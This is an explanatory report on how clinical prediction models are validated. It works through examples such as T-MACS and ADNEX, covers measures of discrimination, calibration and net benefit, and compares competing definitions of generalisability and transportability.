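# Generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models: definitions and measurement

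## Prediction models, validation and measures of performance

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that turns a patient's characteristics, such as age, symptoms and blood results, into an estimated risk. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that the patient has a disease now, while prognostic models estimate the chance of a later event, such as death or relapse. Clinicians use these estimates to decide whom to test, treat, admit or send home.

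*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, more than 300 for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19. Very few clinical prediction models come into routine use, partly because developers often do not test them fairly in the patients and clinics they are meant for. A model can predict well in the hospital that supplied its data and badly in another. Researchers discuss this problem under the names generalisability, transportability and external validity, and any discussion of it depends on how they measure the quality of predictions.

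### From characteristics to risk

The Troponin-only Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes decision aid (T-MACS) is a diagnostic model in use across Greater Manchester. For a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, it estimates the chance of an acute coronary syndrome, the family of conditions that includes heart attack. Its developers used logistic regression, the traditional method for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the weighted predictors to a constant, the intercept. The sum is the linear predictor. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, print the one for T-MACS:

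linear predictor = −4.766 + 1.713 × ischaemia on the ECG + 0.847 × crescendo angina + 0.607 × pain radiating to the right arm + 1.417 × pain with vomiting + 2.058 × observed sweating + 1.208 × low blood pressure + 0.089 × troponin T

The first six predictors count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Troponin T is the blood level of a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The linear predictor is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. Since the linear predictor can take any value, positive or negative, a last step converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

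risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−linear predictor))

A patient with none of the six signs and a troponin result of 5 has a linear predictor of −4.766 + 0.089 × 5 = −4.321, which gives a risk of 1.3%. If the patient is visibly sweating, the linear predictor rises by 2.058 and the risk rises to 9.4%. If the ECG also shows ischaemia, a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood, the risk rises to 37%. Sweating always multiplies the odds by about 7.8, but the change in risk depends on the patient's starting risk. According to the protocol of the *PRe-hospital Evaluation of Sensitive TrOponin (PRESTO) Study*, T-MACS sorts patients into four risk bands: below 2%, 2–5%, 5–95%, and 95% or more. The patient at 1.3% is in the lowest band, where doctors can consider immediate discharge.

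Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more complex function, but they still produce one risk estimate per patient, so researchers can test them in the same way.

### Overfitting and internal validation

A prognostic example comes from professional football. Hughes, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Preseason Screening for Injury Prediction*, used five seasons of screening data from Manchester United to predict which players would suffer a muscle injury in the season ahead. They had 317 player-seasons, 138 of them with an injury. From ten candidate predictors a statistical selection kept two, age and the number of muscle injuries in the previous three years:

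linear predictor = −2.384 + 0.091 × age + 0.168 × previous injuries

The model had a c-statistic of 0.64 on the data used to estimate these coefficients. The c-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A model's performance on the data used to develop it is called apparent performance, and it usually overestimates performance in new patients. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that best suit the development data, so the model can be shaped by chance patterns that will not recur in new patients. This is overfitting, and the resulting gap between apparent performance and performance in new patients from the same population is called optimism. Collins and colleagues showed the size of this problem using data on 20,207 trauma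 patients. They fitted models to random samples of different sizes, using four real predictors and ten noise variables. The model built on all the data had a c-statistic of 0.815. In the small samples, the apparent c-statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was far too high on average.

Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied the development data and corrects for optimism. Hughes and colleagues did this by bootstrapping. They drew 200 random samples from their data with replacement, so some player-seasons appeared several times and others not at all. In each sample they repeated the whole model-building procedure, including predictor selection. They then compared each new model's performance in its own sample with its performance in the original data. They took the average difference as the estimate of optimism, and subtracting it lowered the c-statistic from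 0.64 to 0.59.

The same procedure showed that the predicted risks were too spread out on the log-odds scale and gave a factor of 0.718 for correcting this. Hughes and colleagues therefore multiplied both coefficients by 0.718, a method known as shrinkage, and re-estimated the intercept. The predicted risk rose from 32% to 35% for an 18-year-old with no previous injuries and fell from 84% to 75% for a 35-year-old with five. They advised against using the model or testing it elsewhere.

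Many developers split their data at random, build the model on one part and test it on the other. Collins and colleagues advise against this in most cases, because splitting leaves too few patients for either step and lets a researcher try new splits until the result looks good.

### External validation

External validation tests a finished model on data collected separately from the development data. The validator uses the published equation to compute a risk for each new patient, then compares the risks with the observed outcomes. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that this does not mean refitting the model to see whether the coefficients are the same.

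Experts differ on what separates internal from external validation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call validation external when the patients come from a different location, period or setting. Collins and colleagues call it internal when a developer holds back some hospitals or years from a single dataset.

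A model's discrimination can fall substantially on new data. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of 45 studies that predict sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery, reports that one model's c-statistic fell from 0.78 to 0.60 on external data, while another's fell slightly, from 0.738 to 0.730. Only 15 of the 45 studies tested their main model on patients from another period or centre, or had independent investigators do so.

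### Measures of performance

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate 32 performance measures with the ADNEX model, which estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their validation dataset covers 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. If surgeons choose the more extensive operation whenever the estimated risk is 10% or higher, ADNEX flags 414 women with cancer (true positives, TP) and 164 without it (false positives, FP). It does not flag 20 women with cancer (false negatives, FN) and 296 without it (true negatives, TN).

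| Measure | Formula | ADNEX at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of women with cancer whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 414 / 434 = 0.95 |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 296 / 460 = 0.64 |
| Positive predictive value: share of flagged women who have cancer | TP / (TP + FP) | 414 / 578 = 0.72 |
| Negative predictive value: share of unflagged women without cancer | TN / (TN + FN) | 296 / 316 = 0.94 |

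Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose diagnosis is known, but the surgeon does not yet know the diagnosis. The predictive values give the probability that the model's classification is correct, which is what the surgeon needs, but they depend on how common the disease is. If only 5% of the women had cancer, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would drop from 72% to about 12%. All four measures change with the threshold and do not distinguish a risk of 11% from one of 95% when both are above it. They also do not account for the relative harms of a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation.

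The c-statistic measures discrimination without needing a threshold. Across all possible pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, it is the share in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk. For example, if two patients with a disease have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and two without it have 0.5 and 0.1, only the pair with 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order. Three of the four pairs are therefore correct, and the c-statistic is 0.75. For ADNEX it is 0.91.

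The c-statistic depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk, so it does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the c-statistic at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold. There is also no c-statistic above which a model becomes useful.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Its simplest form, calibration-in-the-large, compares totals. The observed/expected ratio (O/E) is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the sum of the predicted risks. In the four-patient example it is 2 / 1.8 = 1.11. For ADNEX it is 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The calibration intercept measures the same discrepancy in log-odds. It is the constant that, when added to every linear predictor, makes the totals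 agree. For ADNEX it is 0.81.

Totals can agree while individual risks are wrong, since overestimates in some patients cancel underestimates in others. The calibration slope picks up one common form of this. The validator fits a new logistic regression in the validation data, with the model's linear predictor as the only predictor:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × linear predictor

The coefficient b is the slope. A value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, the usual sign of overfitting. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, patients with a predicted risk of 88% have an actual risk of 73%, and patients with a predicted risk of 12% have an actual risk of 27%. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found an O/E of 1.01, which looks excellent, but a slope of 0.72. Their breast cancer model, by contrast, had a slope of 1.10,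 which is close to ideal, but there were 27% more recurrences than predicted.

The name "calibration slope" may be misleading. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, argue that the slope does not necessarily measure calibration, although 30 of the 40 papers they examined interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

A calibration curve gives much more detail. It plots the observed frequency against the predicted risk over the whole range, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Many researchers plot only ten groups of patients, which can hide miscalibration. In the heart attack data of Riley and colleagues, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 0.2, where calibration was good. The model overestimated risk above 0.2, but only a smooth curve fitted to the individual patients showed this.

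A model can have a perfect calibration curve and still be useless. For example, a model that gave every woman in the ovarian data a risk of 49% would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell higher-risk women from lower-risk ones. The curve can also average out errors that run in opposite directions in different subgroups, such as women before and after menopause. In practice, the more common problem is that many studies don't plot the curve at all. Only 9 of the 45 studies in *Before Sepsis Strikes* reported an explicit analysis of calibration.

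Improving a model's calibration can lower the share of patients it classifies correctly. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX by refitting its intercept and slope on the validation data. The risks became more accurate, but the share of women classified correctly at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, because the corrected risks were higher and more women without cancer exceeded the threshold. They call such a measure improper, meaning that a wrong model can score better on it than one with the correct probabilities.

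The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 or 0. For the four patients it is (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²) / 4 = 0.165, and lower is better. The score reflects both discrimination and calibration, so a developer cannot tell from a poor value which one to improve. It also depends on how common the outcome is. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of them have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do, so a low score may be weak evidence of a good model when the outcome is rare. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) reports that statisticians have judged the ordinary version unsuitable for assessing clinical utility.

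**Net benefit.** Net benefit addresses utility directly. It counts true positives, subtracts false positives at an exchange rate set by the risk threshold t, and divides by the number of patients N:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

A surgeon who operates at a 10% risk accepts nine needless operations for each cancer treated, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. The net benefit of ADNEX is therefore 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9 = 0.443. This figure is meaningful only in comparison with the two policies that need no model. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, and extensive surgery for all 894 women has a net benefit of 0.428. At this weighting, the difference of 0.014 between ADNEX and surgery for all is equivalent to about 13 fewer needless operations per 100 women, with no additional missed cancers.

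Net benefit depends on the risk threshold, which clinicians and patients have to set. The football model had a higher net benefit than both default policies only at thresholds between 37% and 71%. Hughes and colleagues thought these thresholds too high for a club where 44% of player-seasons included an injury and prevention was inexpensive. Net benefit is also not very sensitive to miscalibration away from the threshold. For example, recalibrating ADNEX raised it only from 0.443 to 0.444. Nor does net benefit measure whether doctors would act on the predictions or whether doing so would improve patients' outcomes.

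### What can differ between two places

Four things can change when a model moves, and the T-MACS equation makes them easy to tell apart.

- **Case mix** is the distribution of patient characteristics. One emergency department may see older patients with more abnormal ECGs than another. Data can also have a narrower case mix than the clinic. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a research cohort restricted to people aged 40 to 69. Some authors count the frequency of the outcome as part of case mix.
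- **Baseline risk** is the risk that remains once the predictors are accounted for, and it corresponds to the intercept. If the true intercept in a second hospital were higher by 0.5, the patient with no signs and a troponin of 5 would have a real risk of 2.1%. T-MACS would still give 1.3% and place the patient in the lowest band.
- **Predictor effects** are the coefficients. Sweating might be a weaker sign of a heart attack in a hot climate, and the weight of 2.058 would then be too large.
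- **Measurement** covers how staff record both predictors and outcomes. The T-MACS equation calls for sweating that a clinician observes, and a hospital that entered what patients reported would be feeding it a different variable. On the outcome side, Reynard and colleagues planned to take heart attacks from hospital diagnosis codes and to have a committee check them, because the codes may be wrong.

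Several of these usually change at once. They can also change within one hospital over time, and Reynard and colleagues note that using T-MACS can itself alter the case mix and the predictor effects.

Researchers in this field use terms inconsistently. Collins and colleagues call even "validation" ill defined. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) criticise the inconsistent terms in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, and their own search illustrates the problem. They searched for titles containing "generalisability", "transportability", "dataset shift" and close variants, and found 1,761 articles, but still missed one of the five papers from which they had drawn the search terms. Because researchers define the key terms in at least five ways, from here on this report names who is using each term.

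## The clinical definition of transportability

*Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information*, a 1999 paper by Amy Justice, Kenneth Covinsky and Jesse Berlin, divides generalisability into reproducibility and transportability. A model is reproducible if it predicts accurately in patients who were not in the development data but come from the same population. It is transportable if it predicts accurately in patients from a different but plausibly related population. In both cases, Justice, Covinsky and Berlin judge accuracy by calibration and discrimination.

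Hughes and colleagues tested their football model's reproducibility at Manchester United by bootstrapping. Resampling the club's records cannot show whether the model is transportable, meaning whether it would work for another club's players.

Justice, Covinsky and Berlin treat the model as a black box. Testing it requires only its predictions and the patients' outcomes, so the same test works even for the bowel cancer staging systems they use as examples.

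### Five kinds of transportability

Developers usually build a model on data from one period and place, collected in one way, with one range of disease severity and one length of follow-up. Justice, Covinsky and Berlin name a kind of transportability for each of these limits.

Historical transportability is a model's ability to stay accurate in patients from a different time period. Spiral CT scanners, for example, show the blood vessels of the lungs better than older scanners did. Moons, Altman and colleagues (2009) point out in *Prognosis and prognostic research* that patients whose lung clots are found on a spiral scan may therefore have a better prognosis, on average, than those whose clots were found on older machines. A model developed in the earlier period would then overestimate the newer patients' risk.

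One test of geographic transportability involved EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery from 17 characteristics and was developed with data from eight European countries. Altman, Vergouwe and colleagues (2009) describe a test in Australia, where the patients were older (41% were over 70, against 27% of the Europeans) and sicker (15% had had a recent heart attack, against 10%). Yet in three risk groups, half as many patients died as EuroSCORE predicted. The model still discriminated between higher-risk and lower-risk patients.

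Methodologic transportability concerns how staff define and record the data. A Canadian model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, includes the doctor's judgement that another diagnosis is just as likely. General practitioners may have less experience in coding this item, and a wrong entry makes the predicted risk inaccurate. A model for nausea after surgery includes a history of nausea after earlier anaesthesia. A "no" may mean that the patient tolerated an earlier anaesthetic well or has never had one.

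Spectrum transportability concerns the range and severity of disease. General practitioners refer patients selectively, so hospital patients tend to have a narrower range of characteristics, later-stage disease and worse outcomes. The thrombosis model had a sensitivity of 90% and a negative predictive value of 97% in Canadian hospital patients, but 79% and 88% in Dutch general practice.

The last kind concerns the follow-up interval. A model that predicts neurological damage after childhood bacterial meningitis was developed in children followed for at most 3.3 years, and it performed poorly when validated in children followed for up to 10 years. Moons and colleagues (2009) suggest another possible cause, which is that the validation group had mainly mild damage, whereas the developers had also counted severe damage and death.

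The other examples also involve more than one change. EuroSCORE was applied on another continent, and the data used to develop it dated from 1995. The thrombosis model was applied to a wider range of patients by less experienced assessors. A model that predicts well when several things change together has passed a hard test, but if it predicts poorly, the test does not show which change was responsible.

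### Trust through varied tests

Justice, Covinsky and Berlin compare the claim that a model generalises to a scientific hypothesis. No study can prove it for every future clinic, but a test in a new setting can refute it. Accurate predictions in more numerous and diverse settings give better grounds for expecting accuracy in an untested one. This is a strong argument because nobody can validate every model in every clinic, so doctors usually have to reason from results elsewhere.

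Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, see a resemblance between testing a model's transportability and the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that scientific theories gain credibility by surviving attempts to refute them. Moons, Kengne and colleagues (2012), in *Risk prediction models*, argue that the test is stronger the more the new situation differs from the development study.

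Justice, Covinsky and Berlin also rank the evidence for a model. Medical Algorithms, an online catalogue of clinical scores, summarises their hierarchy in six levels. Level 0 is internal validation, and level 1 is validation in new patients at the same location. Level 2 requires validation at one outside location, level 3 requires validation at several outside locations, and level 4 requires several independent validations. At level 5, these validations also cover more than one follow-up time.

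Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, describe a similar scale by Reilly and Evans with advice for clinicians. After a successful validation in one setting, doctors may use the model cautiously in patients like those in the development study. After successful validations in varied settings, they may be confident in its predictions. They need a further study of whether using the model improves care before they use it to direct treatment.

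Some models pass several tests. One that distinguishes the causes of acute meningitis had a c-statistic of 0.97 in its development population and 0.98 in two validation populations. Moons and colleagues (2009) call such success rare.

### Statistical and clinical validity

The contrast between a statistical and a clinical question predates the 1999 paper. In 1992 J. A. Knottnerus, a Dutch general practitioner and epidemiologist, published a two-page comment, *Prediction rules: statistical reproducibility and clinical similarity*. It directly followed *Reproducibility of predictor variables from a validated clinical rule* (1992), a study of a rule for detecting pneumonia. The rule had a c-statistic of 0.816 in its development cohort and 0.821 in its validation cohort. To test whether the same predictors would be selected again, the researchers drew 200 random samples of 250 and 500 patients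 from the 905 in the development cohort, and in each sample repeated the statistical selection among 31 candidate predictors.

Resampling of this kind can establish whether a rule is statistically reproducible, but to judge whether another practice's patients are clinically similar to those 905, a doctor has to know something about both groups. Debray and colleagues credit their distinction between statistical reproducibility and clinical transportability to Knottnerus; Justice, Covinsky and Berlin; and Altman and Royston.

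Altman and Royston (2000), in *What do we mean by validating a prognostic model?*, start from the usual meaning of validation, that a model works satisfactorily for patients other than those it was developed on. They distinguish statistical validity, the agreement between predictions and outcomes over the whole range of risk, from clinical validity, which is whether the model performs well enough for its purpose. Clinical validity depends on the decision at hand and on the alternatives.

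A model can fail the statistical test and still be useful for a particular purpose. In Australia, the risks predicted by EuroSCORE were about twice the real ones, so a surgeon could not honestly quote them to a patient, but they could still help sort patients into higher and lower risk. Another model, which estimates the chance of natural pregnancy in couples with unexplained subfertility, has a c-statistic below 0.70. Researchers still used it to choose couples with an intermediate chance for a clinical trial, because it is well calibrated and was the best model available.

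### Temporal, geographical and domain validation

Later researchers shortened the list of five. Toll, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Validation, updating and impact of clinical prediction rules*, distinguish temporal, geographical and domain validation. Moons and colleagues (2012) define these by the source of the new patients. In temporal validation they come from the same institution in a different, preferably later, period. In geographical validation they come from other institutions or countries. In domain validation they are very different from the original patients, such as children when the developers studied adults.

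This list includes the historical, geographic and spectrum kinds of transportability under new names. Differences in method no longer have their own heading, and Moons and colleagues (2012) describe them as common when the place changes. The follow-up interval has no heading either, although a different interval can change the risk a model has to predict.

de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, drew on 33 papers, from Justice, Covinsky and Berlin onwards, and linked each type of validation to a goal, a method and a stakeholder, meaning the people who need the result. For completeness they include internal validation, by bootstrapping or by cross-validation. In cross-validation the developer divides the data into parts and tests on each part a model built on all the others.

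| Validation | Goal | Method | Who needs the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Estimate performance in the development population, corrected for optimism | Cross-validation or bootstrapping | The developer |
| Temporal | Check performance over time at the original setting and detect changes in the data | Test on later patients from that setting | Clinicians and administrators who plan to use the model there |
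| Geographical | Find out how performance varies between places | Test at new sites, or build the model on all sites but one, test it on that site and repeat for every site | Clinicians at the new site; also manufacturers, insurers and governing bodies |
| Domain | Check performance in a different clinical context | Test on data from the new context | Clinicians in that context; also manufacturers, insurers and governing bodies |

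De Hond and colleagues count a change in medical background, setting or demographics as a new domain. Examples are moving from emergency to surgical patients, from a nursing home to a hospital, or from adults to children.

Stakeholders need different types of validation, which changes how to read the 1999 hierarchy. A hospital that wants to keep using its own model needs temporal validation and may have little use for results from another country, while a manufacturer that sells the model widely needs results from many places. De Hond and colleagues, like advocates of targeted validation, argue that researchers should match validation to the intended use. For example, a model for deciding on prostate biopsies has little or no use outside its domain, so its developers may have no reason to do domain validation.

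Papers also disagree about how transportability relates to generalisability. Justice, Covinsky and Berlin make transportability one half of generalisability. For de Hond and colleagues, external validity assesses transportability and "encompasses three generalizability types". Altman and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms. *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide to prediction models for cancer doctors, lists transportability as a third type of external validation, alongside temporal and geographical. If a paper reports only that a model is "transportable", a reader cannot tell which of these was tested.

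### The measures that follow

Although the vocabulary differs, the test is the same. The validator applies the unchanged model to new patients and measures its discrimination and calibration, without adjusting for differences in case mix. *External validation of a Cox prognostic model* (Royston and Altman, 2013) defines successful validation as satisfactory discrimination and calibration in the validation sample.

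Altman and colleagues ask whether performance on the new data is the same as, or close to, performance on the development data. In their example of a failure, the c-statistic fell from 0.75 to 0.63, and the observed risks covered a much smaller range than the predicted ones. They warn against using a significance test to judge this. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares observed and predicted numbers of events, often misses poor calibration, but in very large samples it gives significant results even when the errors are small. They suggest setting an acceptable level of performance in advance, though they admit it is unclear how to choose one.

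The ADVANCE model predicts cardiovascular disease in people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers tested it on 1,836 patients from another trial, 183 of whom had a cardiovascular event within four years. The c-statistic was 0.685, and the model predicted 18% fewer events than occurred. The researchers then replaced its baseline risk and average predictor values with those of the new patients, after which it predicted 13% more events than occurred, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the clinical definition, the results before this adjustment are the measure of transportability, because they describe the published model available to doctors. The adjusted version is a new model, and Moons and colleagues (2012) recommend testing adjusted models again elsewhere.

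Unadjusted figures can mislead when the new sample differs from the patients doctors would assess. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* (2026) combines MRI findings with a blood marker in a model that estimates the risk of prostate cancer that needs attention. Its developers applied the model unchanged at two other centres, with 91 and 29 patients. The c-statistics were 0.83 and 0.88, and the calibration slopes were 0.96 and 0.91. Both samples contained an unusually high share of men with confirmed cancer, so the developers caution that the calibration results do not show that the predicted risks would be accurate in ordinary patients before a biopsy. The c-statistic at the smaller centre was also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.

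### How different, and how closely related?

The main weakness of the definition is that it gives no way to measure how "different but related" two populations are. Moons and colleagues (2009) themselves ask when a new population is similar enough to justify validating and using a model. Moons and colleagues (2012) answer that related patients are those suspected of having the same disease for a diagnostic model, and those at risk of the same event for a prognostic model. This rules out irrelevant patients but does not measure how much the others differ from the development population. For T-MACS, patients with chest pain would qualify equally whether they were in the next hospital or in a rural clinic on another continent.

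The names of the three types don't measure the distance either. De Hond and colleagues give two examples of temporal validation. The 4C Mortality Score, for patients in hospital with covid-19, was developed on patients recruited up to 20 May 2020 and tested on those recruited over the next six weeks. A model for intensive care patients in Amsterdam was developed on data from 2004 to March 2016 and tested on later data, up to 2019. The border between types is also unclear. De Hond and colleagues describe leaving out one site at a time as a geographical design, but they count a study that did this with three Dutch hospitals as domain validation, because the hospitals were of different kinds.

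The same change of domain can affect models differently. Models for nausea after surgery that were developed in adults predicted much worse in children, and researchers built a separate model for children. A British model for outcomes in intensive care was also developed in adults, but it was accurate in children.

Without a measure of how much the new population differs from the development population, both good and bad results are hard to interpret. Debray and colleagues note that an external validation in patients with a very similar case mix may test only reproducibility, so a good result there is weak evidence of transportability. After a bad result, the model's defenders can say that the new population was not related. If they can decide this after seeing the result, no test can refute the claim that the model is transportable, and the comparison with Popper no longer holds.

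One reply is that clinical judgement supplies the missing measure, because doctors know how patients reach a clinic and how colleagues treat them, and can use this knowledge to predict where a model will perform poorly. Moons and colleagues (2009) expect a model to lose more accuracy when it moves from hospital to general practice than the reverse, because hospital patients are largely a selected subgroup of those in general practice. They say this needs more research. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that models generalise better when the predictor values in the new population lie within the range seen in the development population.

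*Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026), a review of models for peritonitis in dialysis patients, shows why local knowledge matters. Microbes, antibiotic policies and the point at which doctors remove an infected catheter differ between centres and countries, so testing a model at another hospital in the same network may miss the differences that matter most, even though it counts as geographical validation. Only one of the models had undergone any independent external validation, which was limited and took place within a single national registry.

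There is also some evidence that relatedness predicts performance. de Hond and colleagues cite a study of 158 external validations of 104 cardiovascular models, in which the models performed better in closely related cohorts than in distantly related ones. A judgement of relatedness is most convincing when researchers record it before they see how the model performs, though two clinicians may still disagree. Debray and colleagues have tried to calculate relatedness from patient data instead, but they still call clinical expertise "paramount" because cohorts may differ in an important characteristic that the model leaves out.

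## Definitions based on the target population

Researchers who study treatment effects first specify the target population, the patients they want to draw conclusions about. They then ask whether the study's participants belonged to it, rather than how closely related two populations are.

Degtiar and Rose (2023), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, use "generalisability" when the study population is a subset of the target population, as when researchers extend a result from a few regions to the whole country. They use "transportability" when the study population lies at least partly outside the target population, as when researchers extend a result from one county to another. In their main example, a doctor reads about a cancer trial and wants to know what the treatment would do for patients at the doctor's own clinic. The doctor is generalising the result if the trial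 took place at that clinic, and transporting it if the trial took place elsewhere.

Older papers use "generalisability" for both concepts. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin among American doctors. The trial's 1988 report discusses, as a single question of generalisability, whether aspirin would also help doctors who were unwilling or ineligible to take part, and American men who were not doctors. Webster-Clark and colleagues count only the question about doctors as generalisability, because the trial recruited doctors. They class applying the result to other men as transportability, because those men could not have entered the trial whatever their age or health.

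The distinction affects the analysis. Researchers who generalise a result can model how a person's characteristics changed the chance of joining the study, while those who transport it can only compare the characteristics of two separate groups. Degtiar and Rose add that researchers who transport a result cannot adjust for a characteristic that separates the two populations. For example, a trial run only in teaching hospitals has no data on community clinics, so it cannot show whether the type of site changes the treatment's effect.

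These methods are still new. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) found 64 studies that had transported an estimated effect by December 2024, and 44 of them were mainly about developing a method.

### From treatment effects to prediction models

In an October 2026 scoping review, Ploddi and colleagues apply the same distinction to prediction models. A model is generalisable if it maintains its performance in a target population that includes the development population as a non-random subset, and transportable if it does so in a target population separate from the development population.

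Their example is a model that predicts cardiovascular disease, developed on adults in Manchester hospitals. Using it in all UK hospitals is a matter of generalisability, because the Manchester hospitals are among them. Using it in primary care is a matter of transportability, because primary care patients are a different population. Justice, Covinsky and Berlin would have called testing the model in hospitals elsewhere in the UK a test of geographic transportability, so the same study can be described as testing either generalisability or transportability.

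The definitions do not cover every case. A preprint of December 2024 distinguished generalisability from transportability only by whether the target population contains the development population or is separate from it. The 2026 version adds an "over-arching population", whose members all share one data-generating process. The development and target populations belong to the same over-arching population in generalisability and to different ones in transportability. Ploddi and colleagues treat UK hospital care as one over-arching population and UK primary care as another. Using the Manchester model in a single London hospital would then be neither generalisability, because the hospital's patients are separate from the Manchester patients, nor transportability, because both groups belong to the same over-arching population. Degtiar and Rose would call it transportability.

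The addition also assumes that all UK hospitals share one data-generating process, so that Manchester differs from the rest only in which patients it has. But hospitals may also differ in how staff record symptoms or how well they treat patients, and researchers usually validate a model to discover such differences.

Matthew Sperrin and Glen Martin, who co-wrote the 2026 review, had earlier used "generalisability" in another sense. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) uses it for performance across several populations and settings, each relevant to the model's intended use. A model can generalise in one sense but not the other. Suppose that a model predicts 100 heart attacks in the hospitals of each of two regions, and that 150 occur in one region and 50 in the other. Across both regions the observed/expected ratio is 200/200 = 1, so the model's overall calibration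 generalises to the combined population in the 2026 sense. It does not generalise in the 2022 sense, because the ratio is 1.5 in one region and 0.5 in the other.

### Performance as a quantity to estimate

A hospital considering a model may have records of its patients' characteristics but not their outcomes, perhaps because the outcome takes years to appear or requires a specialised test. Under the clinical definition, it cannot test the model without those outcomes. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, treat the model's performance in such a population as an unknown number that researchers can estimate using outcomes from elsewhere.

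Their method needs two sets of data. The source population supplies both patient characteristics, which statisticians call covariates, and outcomes. The target population supplies covariates only. The quantity to estimate is the model's mean squared error in the target population, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the Brier score. Two conditions make the estimate possible:

- **Equal risk.** Patients with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means that they have the same risk.
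- **Overlap.** Every combination of covariates that occurs in the target population can also occur in the source population.

Both conditions are about the populations, not the model, so researchers can estimate even a badly wrong model's error in the target population. The covariates can differ from the model's predictors. T-MACS, for example, does not use age. If older patients had a higher risk than younger ones with the same signs and troponin level, and the target population were older, researchers would have to include age among the covariates to satisfy the equal-risk condition.

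The overlap condition requires the source population to include patients with the same characteristics as those in the target population, but the two populations need not share any patients. For example, a patient in Leeds and a patient in Manchester can have the same age, symptoms and troponin level. The condition would fail if the source data came from UK Biobank, whose participants were aged 40 to 69, and the target population included 80-year-olds. Ploddi and colleagues doubt that weighting methods help when the development and target populations do not overlap, because nobody in one population could have been sampled from the other. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021), however, designed their method mainly for separate populations.

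### Prediction error modifiers and weighting

Even when both conditions hold, a model's performance can differ between the two populations. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021) call a covariate a prediction error modifier if the size of a model's errors varies with it. Whether a covariate is a prediction error modifier depends on the model and the performance measure.

Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.05 in low-risk patients and 0.20 in high-risk patients. Risk group is then a prediction error modifier. Low-risk patients make up 80% of the source population and 40% of the target population.

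| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score in the group | 0.05 | 0.20 | |
| Share of the source population | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08 |
| Share of the target population | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.14 |
| Weight (target share / source share) | 0.5 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.20 = 0.14 |

The last row calculates the target score from source data. Low-risk patients are half as common in the target population and high-risk patients are three times as common, so they get weights of one half and three. For each kind of patient, the model predicts equally well in both populations, but its overall score is much worse in the target population. The definition of Ploddi and colleagues is based on maintained performance, and this model has not maintained its Brier score.

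With many covariates, researchers cannot count the share of patients in every combination. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2021) therefore pool the source and target patients and fit a model, such as a logistic regression, for the probability that a patient with given covariates comes from the source data. They give each source patient a weight equal to the inverse of the odds of coming from the source data:

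weight = probability of coming from the target data / probability of coming from the source data

The estimate is then:

target Brier score = sum over source patients of [weight × (outcome − predicted risk)²] / number of target patients

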